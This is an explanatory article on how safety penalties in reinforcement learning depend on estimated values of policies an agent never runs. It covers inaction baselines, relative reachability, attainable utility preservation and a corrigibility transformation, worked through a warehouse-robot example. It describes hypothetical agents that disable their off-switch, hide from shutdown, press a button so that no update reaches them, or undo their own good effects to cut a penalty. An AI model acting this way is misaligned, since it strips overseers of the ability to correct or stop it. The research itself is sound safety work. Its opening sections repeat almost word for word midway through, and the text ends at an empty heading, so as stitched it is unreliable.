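# How reliably safety penalties that depend on the value of policies an agent never runs can be estimated

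## What is a counterfactual policy value, and why is it hard to know?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from a numerical signal, the reward. The agent learns whatever behaviour collects the most reward, so anything the reward leaves out has no influence on what it learns. Some researchers in AI safety therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent does damage, closes off options or resists correction. Computing such a penalty often requires comparing what the agent does with something it does not do, such as staying idle. A counterfactual policy value is the expected outcome of behaviour that the agent never follows. Engineers usually have to estimate it from records of other behaviour, a problem called off-policy evaluation.

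### The robot and the crate

A robot carrying parcels through a warehouse to a loading dock finds a crate in the aisle. It can push the crate aside, wait for a worker to move it, or take another aisle. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a toy version of this problem used in safety research. In a small grid, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer path leaves the box movable.

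A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the robot and the crate. An action is something the robot can do in that state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "always push" or "go round nine times in ten and otherwise wait". After each action, the robot receives a reward and the world moves to a new state. The horizon, H, is the number of decisions whose rewards count toward the total. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third decision counts as 8.1.

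The value of a policy is the expected total reward from following it. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, write it for a policy π as

v^π = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H ],

where r₁ is the reward at the first decision and E stands for the average over everything that chance can affect: the starting state, the policy's own random choices and the way the world responds. V^π(s) is the same quantity for a robot that starts in state s. The Q-value, Q^π(s, a), fixes the first action as well. It is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s now and following π afterwards. If π is "go round every obstacle", then the Q-value of pushing is what the robot can expect if it pushes this once and goes round everything later.

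### A penalty with another policy inside it

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 1 for every minute it takes. Pushing takes 2 minutes, going round takes 5 and waiting takes 9, so the three choices earn 8, 5 and 1, and the robot learns to push. But a push wedges the crate in a corner four times in ten, and a wedged crate blocks a storage bay and costs the staff ten of the twenty shipments they would otherwise make that shift. The task reward has no term for this loss. A penalised objective adds one:

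R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a).

R is the task reward, and λ, the penalty weight, sets how much the penalty counts against it. Krakovna and colleagues use this form with a penalty that measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, such as the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing. They want λ to be large enough to stop an agent from walking through a vase to save a few seconds, but small enough to let it break eggs when its task is to make an omelette. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) interpret λ loosely as how strongly the designers suspect that the task reward is wrong. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same form. Its objective is an outcome minus a weight times a rate of harm, and the harm can be measured against the action a baseline policy would take.

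For the warehouse, a natural penalty is how much worse off the staff are than if the robot had waited. Waiting is then the baseline policy, the reference behaviour for the comparison, and

Penalty(s, a) = max{ 0, V^wait(s) − Q^π(s, a) },

where V and Q now count the staff's shipments instead of the robot's points. With the true numbers, the choices compare as follows.

| Action | Task reward | Expected shipments | Penalty | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 1 |
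|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 8 | 16 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Go round | 5 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait | 1 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At λ = 0.5 pushing still scores higher, but at any weight above 0.75 going round scores higher. These results depend on V^wait, the value of waiting, being 20 shipments. A robot that pushes or goes round never runs the waiting policy, so it never observes that value. If the engineers estimate V^wait at 18, the penalty for pushing at λ = 1 drops to 2, pushing totals 6 points against 5 for going round, and the robot pushes. Any estimate below 19 has the same effect.

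Comparisons with inaction are hard to avoid in this field because they distinguish doing harm from falling short of the best possible result. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets the threshold between beneficial and detrimental performance at the value that results when nobody deploys the agent.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes seeing, doing and imagining. "If I brake hard, will my vehicle avoid an accident?" is a question about doing. "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" is about imagining, because it concerns a case whose outcome is already known. A policy value belongs under doing, so the word "counterfactual" can mislead here. The value is an average over all the shifts in which a crate blocks the aisle, not a fact about any particular shift. Whether waiting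 would have saved the crate that got stuck last Tuesday is a question about imagining, which is harder to answer.

### Running a policy and estimating its value from records

The direct way to estimate V^wait is to make the robot wait at every blocked aisle, count shipments over many shifts, and average the counts. If we repeated this whole exercise many times, the bias would be the gap between the average estimate and the true value, and the variance would measure how widely the estimates scattered around their average. A confidence interval is a range based on this scatter, calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, often 95%.

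Running the policy gives an unbiased estimate of its value, as long as the warehouse does not change, and more shifts reduce the variance. The number needed depends on how strict the guarantee must be. Jiang and Li cite Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the results are independent and lie within a known range b. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of n results is then within b·√(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the truth. If a shift can bring anything from 0 to 40 shipments, estimating the average to within one shipment at 95% confidence takes nearly 3,000 shifts. If the averages are instead assumed to follow a bell curve, and single shifts have a standard deviation of 5 shipments, about 100 shifts are enough. Jiang and Li remark that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice and that researchers use the bell-curve approximation instead. The approximation gives up the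 strict guarantee, which matters more for a safety penalty than for most uses.

Jiang and Li give four reasons for not running a policy to find its value: expense, risk, ethics and law. Leaving a robot idle for a hundred shifts is expensive. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about trial and error in general, which is expensive in robotics and dangerous in driving or medicine. Waiting is at least harmless, but other policies that a penalty may refer to are not. To measure what an agent would gain by refusing a correction, somebody would have to let it refuse. Some trials also cannot be undone. The crate in the corner stays there, and Turner and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a factory robot breaks expensive equipment before its designers can fix the reward.

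The number of policies is another obstacle. The penalty of Turner and colleagues uses auxiliary rewards, which are reward functions other than the task's own that serve only to measure what the agent could still achieve. Their experiments used 30 of them by default, on small grids, and each has its own best policy with its own Q-values for acting and for doing nothing. Nobody could run all these policies from every state of a real warehouse. The robot also cannot return to the moment before a push to try waiting, except in a simulator, and then the estimate is only as accurate as the simulator.

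Off-policy evaluation instead estimates the value of one policy, the target policy, from existing records produced by another, the behaviour policy. Levine and colleagues describe learning from such records as answering "what if" questions. They say the main difficulty is distributional shift, which occurs when a model fitted to the situations in the data is applied to those a different policy would bring about. They illustrate the problem with a result about imitation, in which a learner copies correct actions from recorded states and errs with probability ε on states of that kind. Over H decisions, the best available bound on its expected number of errors grows as H²ε, because one slip can lead to unfamiliar states in which more slips follow. If the learner can also gather data by running its own policy, and is given the correct actions for the new states, the bound grows only as Hε. With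 an error rate of 1% and 100 decisions, the bounds are 100 errors and 1 error respectively, ignoring constants. Although this result is about copying actions, drift into unfamiliar states also affects estimates of a policy's value.

### What the records must satisfy

An estimate from records is trustworthy only under certain conditions, which *A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022) states formally. One is that the recorded reward must be the one the recorded action produces, with no spill-over from other decisions. The three that cause most of the problems are coverage, the absence of unobserved confounders, and a correct description of the state or model.

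Coverage is the degree to which the data contain the situations and actions that the target policy would produce. At a minimum, the behaviour policy must give some probability to every action the target policy might take. If earlier robots always pushed, the log has no instance of waiting at a blocked aisle, and any figure for V^wait is a guess. According to *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026), missing coverage biases the estimates, while weak coverage increases the variance of methods that reweight the records and the extrapolation error of methods that fit a model to them. Weak coverage is easy to overlook because an action can be common in the log while long runs of it are rare. If the robot decides afresh every minute and the old policy waited one time in ten, single minutes of waiting are common, but nine in a row occur about once in a billion attempts. Inaction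 baselines are prone to this problem because a useful robot seldom stands still for long.

An unobserved confounder is an unrecorded factor that influenced both the recorded action and its outcome. If supervisors told robots to wait mostly on quiet shifts, when there was little to ship, and the log doesn't record how busy each shift was, waiting will look worse than it is. Suppose half of all shifts are busy, with 24 shipments, and half are quiet, with 16, so the true average is 20. If supervisors ordered waiting three times as often on quiet shifts, the recorded average for waiting is 18, low enough to make pushing look like the best choice at λ = 1. A million more shifts from the same warehouse would give 18 again, with a narrower confidence interval. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* describes the problem using two distributions.

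## What is a counterfactual policy value, and why is it hard to know?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions using a numerical signal, the reward. The agent learns whatever behaviour collects the most reward, so anything the reward leaves out does not affect what it learns. Some researchers in AI safety therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent does damage, closes off options or resists correction. Computing this penalty often requires comparing what happens with what would have happened if the agent had done something else, such as stay idle. A counterfactual policy value is the expected outcome of behaviour that the agent never follows. Engineers usually have to estimate it from records of other behaviour, a problem called off-policy evaluation.

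### The robot and the crate

A robot carrying parcels through a warehouse to a loading dock finds a crate in the aisle. It can push the crate aside, wait for a worker to move it, or take another aisle. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a toy version of this problem used in safety research, a small grid in which the shortest path to the goal irreversibly pushes a box into a corner, while a slightly longer path avoids this.

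The state describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the robot and the crate. An action is something the robot can do in that state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "always push" or "go round nine times in ten and otherwise wait". After each action the robot receives a reward and the world moves to a new state. The horizon, H, is the number of decisions whose rewards are added up. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 at the third decision counts as 8.1.

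The value of a policy is the expected total reward from following it. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, define it for a policy π in effect as

v^π = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H ],

where r₁ is the reward at the first decision and E stands for the average over everything that chance can affect: the starting state, the policy's own random choices and the way the world responds. V^π(s) is the same quantity for a robot that starts in state s. The Q-value, Q^π(s, a), fixes the first action as well. It is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s now and following π afterwards. If π is "go round every obstacle", then the Q-value of pushing is what the robot can expect if it pushes this once and goes round everything later.

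### A penalty with another policy inside it

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 1 for every minute it takes. Pushing takes 2 minutes, going round takes 5 and waiting takes 9, so the three choices earn 8, 5 and 1, and the robot learns to push. But a push wedges the crate in a corner four times in ten, and a wedged crate blocks a storage bay and costs the staff ten of the twenty shipments they would otherwise make that shift. The task reward has no term for this loss. A penalised objective adds one:

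R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a).

R is the task reward, and λ, the penalty weight, sets how much the penalty counts against it. Krakovna and colleagues use this form, with the penalty measuring how far the world has moved from a baseline, such as the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing. They want λ high enough that an agent won't walk through a vase to save a little time, but low enough that it will still break eggs when its task is to make an omelette. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) say that λ loosely expresses how strongly the designers suspect that the task reward is wrong. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this form. Its objective is an outcome minus a weight times a rate of harm, and the harm can be measured against the action a baseline policy would take.

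For the warehouse, a natural penalty is how much worse off the staff are than if the robot had waited. Waiting is then the baseline policy, the reference behaviour for the comparison, and

Penalty(s, a) = max{ 0, V^wait(s) − Q^π(s, a) },

where V and Q now count the staff's shipments instead of the robot's points. With the true numbers, the choices compare as follows.

| Action | Task reward | Expected shipments | Penalty | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 1 |
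|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 8 | 16 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Go round | 5 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait | 1 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Pushing still scores higher at λ = 0.5, but going round scores higher at any weight above 0.75. These results assume that V^wait, the value of waiting, is 20 shipments. A robot that pushes or goes round never runs the waiting policy, so it never observes that value. At λ = 1, the robot pushes if the engineers estimate V^wait at anything below 19. An estimate of 18, for example, lowers the penalty for pushing to 2, so pushing totals 6 points against 5 for going round.

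Comparisons with inaction are hard to avoid in this field because they distinguish doing harm from falling short of the best possible result. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets the threshold between beneficial and detrimental performance at the value that results when nobody deploys the agent.

The word "counterfactual" can mislead here, because a policy value is an average over all the shifts in which a crate blocks the aisle, not a claim about any particular shift. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes seeing, doing and imagining. Whether braking hard will avoid an accident is a question about doing, while whether hard braking prevented an accident is a question about imagining, because the outcome is already known. Estimating a policy value is a question about doing. Asking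 whether waiting would have saved the crate that got stuck last Tuesday is a question about imagining, which is harder to answer.

### Running a policy and estimating its value from records

The direct way to learn V^wait is to make the robot wait at every blocked aisle and count shipments over many shifts. The average of those counts is an estimate, but it can be wrong because of bias or variance. Bias is the gap between the true value and the average estimate over many repetitions of the whole exercise. Variance measures how widely the individual estimates would scatter around that average. A confidence interval is a range based on this scatter, computed by a procedure that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, often 95%.

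Running the policy gives an unbiased estimate of its value, as long as the warehouse does not change, and running more shifts reduces the variance. The number of shifts needed depends on how strict a guarantee one wants. Jiang and Li cite Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the results are independent and lie within a known range of width b. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average of n results is then within b·√(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the true value. If a shift can bring anything from 0 to 40 shipments, estimating the average to within one shipment at 95% confidence takes nearly 3,000 shifts. If one instead assumes that the averages follow a bell curve and that single shifts have a standard deviation of 5 shipments, about 100 shifts are enough. Jiang and Li remark that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so researchers use the bell-curve approximation instead.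 The approximation gives up the strict guarantee, which matters more for a safety penalty than for most uses.

Leaving a robot idle for a hundred shifts to measure the value of waiting would be expensive. Jiang and Li list expense, risk, ethics and law as reasons not to run a policy to find its value. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) similarly says that trial and error is expensive in robotics and dangerous in driving or medicine. Waiting is at least harmless, but a penalty may also refer to policies that are not. To measure what an agent would gain by refusing a correction, somebody would have to let it refuse. Some trials also do permanent damage. The crate in the corner stays there, and Turner and colleagues give a similar example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment before its designers can fix the reward.

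The number of policies also makes these values hard to know. The penalty of Turner and colleagues uses auxiliary rewards, which are reward functions separate from the task's own and used only to measure what the agent could still achieve. Their experiments, on very small grids, used 30 auxiliary rewards by default. Each has its own best policy, with its own Q-values for acting and for doing nothing. Nobody could run all these policies from every state of a real warehouse. The robot also can't return to the moment before a push to try waiting, except in a simulator, where the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the simulator.

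Off-policy evaluation instead estimates the value of one policy, the target policy, from existing records produced by another, the behaviour policy. Levine and colleagues describe learning from such records as answering "what if" questions. They say the main difficulty is distributional shift, which arises because a model fitted to the situations in the data is then applied to the situations a different policy would bring about. They illustrate this with a result about imitation, in which a learner copies correct actions from recorded states and errs with probability ε on states of that kind. Over H decisions, the best possible bound on its expected number of errors grows as H²ε, because one error can lead to unfamiliar states where the learner makes more. If the learner can also run its own policy and get the correct actions for the states it reaches, the bound grows only as Hε. With an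 error rate of 1% and 100 decisions, the bounds are 100 errors and 1 error, ignoring constants. The result is about copying actions, but drift into unfamiliar states also affects estimates of a policy's value.

### What the records must satisfy

*A Review of Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Shi and Kallus, 2022) formally states the conditions that must hold for an estimate from records to be trustworthy. One is that the recorded reward must result from the recorded action, with no spill-over from other decisions. Most problems, however, come from poor coverage, unobserved confounders and wrong descriptions of the state or model.

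Coverage is how fully the data contain the situations and actions that the target policy would produce. At a minimum, the behaviour policy must give some probability to every action that the target policy might take. If earlier robots always pushed, the log has no instance of waiting at a blocked aisle, and any figure for V^wait is a guess. According to *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026), missing coverage biases the estimates, while weak coverage increases the variance of methods that reweight the records and the extrapolation error of methods that fit a model to them. Weak coverage is easy to overlook. Suppose the robot decides afresh every minute and the old policy waited one time in ten. Single minutes of waiting are then common in the log, but nine in a row occur about once in a billion attempts. Baselines of inaction are prone to this problem because a useful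 robot seldom stands still for long.

An unobserved confounder is an unrecorded factor that influenced both the recorded action and its outcome. If supervisors told robots to wait mostly on quiet shifts, when there was little to ship, and the log leaves out how busy the shift was, waiting will look worse than it is. Suppose half of all shifts are busy, with 24 shipments on average, and half are quiet, with 16, so the overall average is 20. If supervisors ordered waiting three times as often on quiet shifts, the recorded average for waiting is 18, which is low enough to make pushing the best choice at λ = 1. A million more shifts from the same warehouse would still give 18, with a narrower confidence interval. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that the outcomes when somebody chose an action can differ from the outcomes if the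 action were imposed, and that the recorded variables alone are generally not enough to determine the latter. Randomising the actions rules out such confounders by construction, as *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out.

Many methods also rely on the Markov property, which means that the next state and reward depend on the past only through the current state and action. The state description must therefore include everything from the past that still matters. If it gives the crate's position but omits that an earlier nudge has tilted it, a fitted model will average over upright and tilted crates and be wrong about both. Jiang and Li warn that bias from a badly chosen model is in general hard to quantify from data. Treating the whole history as the state makes the property hold automatically, but it also makes accurate estimation much harder. Uehara and colleagues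 show that the smallest achievable error generally grows exponentially with the horizon without the Markov property, but only polynomially with it if the policies do not differ too much.

Engineers can search a log for gaps in coverage, and Uehara and colleagues note that statistical tests of the Markov property exist. A hidden cause is harder to find because the log does not record it. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) cautions against treating the assumption of a Markov decision process as proof that confounding is not a problem. The warehouse log could pass every test of the Markov property from one shift to the next and still yield an estimate of 18 for the value of waiting.

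## Which safety penalties need the value of a policy that is never run?

The penalty in the warehouse example used the value of one simple policy, waiting. Most published proposals need more. They require, in rising order of difficulty, the value of a fixed policy that engineers can write down, the value of the best policy for some other reward, the value of behaviour that training makes rare, or the outcome that one particular person would have had. Some combine two of these.

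### Doing nothing as the baseline

According to Krakovna and colleagues, designing a side-effect penalty means choosing a baseline state to compare the world with and a deviation measure that turns the difference into a number. The baseline often comes from a policy of inaction, which always takes the no-op. This action has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. The policy is fixed and known, so nobody has to search for it, but "compared with doing nothing" can mean several things, and each gives a different quantity to estimate.

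The simplest baseline is the starting state, the state of the world when the agent began. Engineers can record it, so the baseline itself doesn't depend on a policy that is never run. However, a penalty that uses this baseline also penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt. They call this behavior interference.

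The inaction baseline removes that incentive. It is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent incurs no penalty for leaving the dish alone. But the baseline creates a different problem if the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore does best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, a behaviour known as offsetting.

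Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. It compares the result of the agent's last action with the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead. The penalty then counts each effect once, when the agent causes it, so breaking the vase afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty.

The stepwise inaction baseline is much easier to estimate than the inaction baseline because logged data cover it far better. At step 20, the inaction baseline requires the distribution of states after twenty idle steps from the start, while the stepwise baseline requires the distribution after one idle step from the state the agent has just left. Long runs of idle steps are much rarer in a log than single ones.

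The two baselines also require different kinds of reasoning. As Naiff and Goel (2023) observe in *Low-impact agency*, the inaction baseline requires counterfactual reasoning, because the agent has in fact been acting, whereas a comparison that starts from the present requires only causal reasoning about the future. Suppose a lorry arrives late during a shift in the warehouse. It would have been late even if the robot had been idle, so the right inaction baseline for that shift includes the late lorry. If the engineers instead use the average over all idle shifts, they penalise the robot for the delay.

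Inaction may also be a bad baseline. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an agent driving a car on a highway would probably crash if it did nothing. Starting the comparison at deployment doesn't help if the agent took over from a human driver at speed. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a winding road, where idling at any moment leads to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest following the road as a better baseline, but say such a policy is hard to define independently of the task. Engineers who adopt it have to estimate the value of following the road, and records of idle cars no longer help them do that.

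### What happens after the first step

The stepwise baseline has a weakness of its own. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would have broken whether or not the agent acted at that step, so the agent never pays for it. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, a prediction of the states that follow if the agent stays idle from now on. One rollout starts from the state after the agent's action and another from the state after an idle step, and the penalty compares them. Turner and colleagues compare the two at a single later time. Krakovna and colleagues use all later times, through the rollout value

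RV_x(s) = (1 − γ) · [ V_x(s₀) + γV_x(s₁) + γ²V_x(s₂) + … ],

where s₀ is s itself, s_k is the state after k idle steps, and V_x is the value of a state by some measure x. (This is the form for a world without chance.) With γ = 0.99, half of the total weight falls on states that come after 69 or more idle steps. Rollouts therefore bring back the long runs of inaction that the stepwise baseline had avoided, and they now start from every state the agent visits. Krakovna and colleagues took the outcomes of no-ops from a perfect model of the environment and left learning without such a model to future work.

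Researchers disagree about which policy the rollout should follow. Turner and colleagues use inaction in both branches. Lindner and colleagues accept inaction for the baseline branch but object to it in the branch that begins with the agent's action. An agent that jumps and then does nothing cannot prepare for its landing, so the rollout makes a harmless jump look dangerous. Lindner and colleagues propose other rollout policies, such as the agent's current one.

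Suppose the warehouse robot can also lift the crate and set it on a shelf. If the rollout freezes the robot after the lift, the robot stands in the aisle holding the crate for the rest of the shift, and the staff make 12 shipments. If the rollout lets the robot finish, they make 20, the same as if it had waited. The penalty for lifting is 8 in the first case and 0 in the second, although the action and the baseline are the same.

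Rolling out the current policy helps with estimation because the robot's own records contain data on what that policy does. But the policy changes throughout training, so an estimate made last week applies to an outdated policy. Rolling out the agent's policy also requires a more complete model of the world than an inaction rollout, because it needs a model of every action the agent might take rather than only of what the no-op does in each state. This comparison comes from the discussion of a 2020 post by Krakovna on baselines, which Flo summarised for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research.

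The same post describes a problem that inaction rollouts don't solve. A car must accelerate to reach its destination, but once it has, doing nothing would take it through a red light and into a pedestrian. The agent receives the penalty for the collision when it accelerates, even if it brakes later. Running the light is then the default, so braking may itself incur a penalty. Krakovna suggests returning to the inaction baseline, under which stopping reduces the penalty, and using the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. For example, an agent that earns reward for as long as the vase stays intact has no reason to put it back on the belt.

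Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to using reward this way. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore the side effects of the rewarded states. Many tasks have no state that marks completion. Finally, an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished gains a reason to resist being switched off.

Naiff and Goel describe a compromise in which the agent commits to a whole policy for a window of τ steps, and the penalty compares the result with idling for the same period. A robot that opens a door on its way to the shop then has a reason to close it if it can do so within the window. The penalty doesn't count damage that appears after the window. Of these variants, this one fits off-policy evaluation most directly because both sides of the comparison are values of stated policies over a stated horizon. None of the variants determines what the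 baseline should be, and an accurate estimate for one can be badly wrong for another.

### The best policy for another goal

A penalty also needs a deviation measure. Krakovna and colleagues first consider how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[ γ_r^N ],

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor. With γ_r = 0.99, a state five steps away has reachability 0.95 and one twenty steps away 0.82. A state that no policy can reach has reachability 0. The unreachability measure is 1 − R(current state; baseline state). It equals 1 after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one.

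Relative reachability corrects this by counting how many states the agent has put out of reach, or further away:

d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max{ R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0 }.

Here s_t is the current state, s′_t is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all |S| states. In a grid with 100 states and no discounting, the penalty is 0.40 if pushing the crate into a corner makes 40 states unreachable that were reachable from the baseline, and 0.05 if pushing it sideways makes 5 unreachable.

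The "max over π" makes this hard to estimate. Relative reachability requires the best policy for reaching every state, evaluated both from where the agent is and from where it would have been. With 100 states, there are up to 10,000 reachabilities to estimate. Krakovna and colleagues approximated them from the transitions their agent had experienced, and initially treated all distinct states as unreachable from one another. As a result, the penalty can miss damage if the agent has explored too little. If the agent has never found a route to a room, the room's estimated reachability is 0 both before and after the agent blocks the door, so blocking the door adds nothing to the penalty.

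Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces "reach state s" with a set of auxiliary rewards R₁, …, R_N. With ∅ for the no-op, the penalty is

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |,

and the agent's new reward is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), with Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Each Qᵢ is the Q-value under the best policy for Rᵢ, so it measures how much of that reward the agent could collect if it took action a now and then pursued only Rᵢ. Dividing by the scale removes the effect of the auxiliary rewards' units. Relative reachability is close to a special case of this penalty with one auxiliary reward for each state, except that it counts only losses.

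Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains as well as losses in what the agent could achieve, to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. If the operators are about to switch the agent off and it hides, it can achieve more under almost any reward than it could if it were off. A penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding.

To work an example, give the warehouse robot three auxiliary rewards, with the following made-up Q-values at the blocked aisle.

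| Auxiliary reward | Q after waiting | Q after pushing | Q after going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the storage bay | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Bring the crate to the dock | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Sweep the aisle | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Sum of absolute differences from waiting | 0 | 10 | 2 |

The scale is 10 + 6 + 4 = 20, so the scaled penalty is 0.5 for pushing and 0.1 for going round. The task reward is 8 for pushing and 5 for going round. With λ = 10, pushing totals 8 − 5 = 3 and going round totals 5 − 1 = 4, so the robot goes round. The totals are equal at λ = 7.5.

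Now suppose the engineers get one of the nine values wrong, estimating the first reward's Q-value for waiting at 6 instead of 10. The differences for pushing become 2, 3 and 1, and those for going round become 3, 0 and 1. The scale falls to 16. Pushing now totals 8 − 10 × 6/16 = 4.25 and going round totals 5 − 10 × 4/16 = 2.5, so the robot pushes. The one error has reduced the penalty on the harmful action and increased the penalty on the harmless one, because every action's penalty contains the same no-op value.

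Running a policy solved this problem for waiting, but it only partly solves it here. The engineers could train a robot to reach the storage bay, let it wait one step at the blocked aisle, and record what it then achieves. If the trained robot takes a clumsy route and scores 6, they learn only that the best policy scores at least 6. Any policy they run gives only a lower bound on the best value. The penalty is the difference between two best values, so if both are estimated by lower bounds, the true penalty could be larger or smaller than the estimate.

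Turner and colleagues avoid separate runs by learning all the auxiliary Q-values from the same experience. After each recorded step from s to s′, the update moves Qᵢ(s, a) towards Rᵢ(s, a) + γ · max Qᵢ(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next action a′. The method therefore finds and evaluates the best policy for each auxiliary reward at the same time, using data from other behaviour.

The comparison with inaction can also fail because the Q-value of idling assumes that the agent follows the best policy afterwards. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the only auxiliary reward pays 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Disabling the switch at once has a Q-value of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at γ = 0.996. Idling for one step has a Q-value of γ/(1 − γ), or 249, because the best policy disables the switch at the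 next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would make it 250. Inaction rollouts restore the large penalty by keeping the agent idle until the shutdown has happened.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) list the need to compute optimal auxiliary Q-functions among the limitations of the original method. Their variant keeps the sum of absolute differences from a baseline action but allows any numerical score in place of Qᵢ, such as a rating from a smaller language model acting as an overseer. With such ratings, there is no need to estimate the value of a policy that is never run. The penalty then measures how differently the overseers rate the action and the baseline, which matches the loss of future options only if their ratings take those options into account.

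### The value of refusing an update

An agent is corrigible if its goal gives it no reason to resist changes that its developers make through agreed channels, including shutdown. Simple incentives tend not to make an agent corrigible. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes an agent that must cross a tile to reach its target and may receive a shutdown request on that tile. A button elsewhere disables such requests. If the developers forbid the agent to refuse requests, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for accepting, it has a reason to trigger requests that nobody would otherwise have made.

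Hudson's solution changes the reward itself instead of subtracting a penalty, but it depends on the same kind of estimate. Every action a comes in two versions: a₀ refuses any update that arrives while the agent carries it out, and a₁ accepts it. If G is the original goal, the new reward is

R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a₀) + δ · 1[i = 1],

where 1[i = 1] equals 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 otherwise, and δ is a small positive bonus. Q_G(s, a₀) is the total reward the agent could expect under G if it refused any update now and then followed the best policy for G. The agent receives this amount whether or not it refuses. The new goal has a discount factor of 0, so later rewards don't count, and the agent is paid when it selects the action, before the consequences occur.

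With made-up values for Hudson's example and δ = 1, the rewards are as follows.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse updates | 8 | 8 |
| Go directly, accept updates | 4 | 9 |
| Press the button first, refuse updates | 6 | 6 |
| Press the button first, accept updates | 6 | 7 |

Under the original goal, the agent does best by going directly and refusing. After the transformation, it does best by going directly and accepting. Pressing the button takes time and no longer benefits the agent.

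Estimation errors can change which route the agent takes, but not whether it prefers accepting an update to refusing it. The two versions of an action share the same estimate of Q_G(s, a₀), so however wrong it is, accepting is still worth exactly δ more than refusing. But if the estimate for going directly falls from 8 to 5, pressing the button and accepting becomes the best option, at 7 points against 6. The agent then prevents any update from reaching it, even though it would accept one that did.

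Successful training makes the estimate harder because refusals disappear from the agent's records as it learns to choose a₁. Hudson notes that a₀ and a₁ lead to the same outcomes when no update arrives, so ordinary records still help with most of the estimate. However, those records contain nothing about what happens after a refusal. If an update arrives at one decision in 100 and the agent refuses one time in 1,000, only one decision in 100,000 supplies that information.

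Hudson suggests making the accepting version accept only with some probability during training, or keeping a small chance of real refusal. Both preserve coverage by having the agent sometimes reject a correction. This does little harm in a simulated grid, but for a capable system in the real world it would mean deliberately allowing the behaviour the method is meant to prevent.

### The same user with a different recommender

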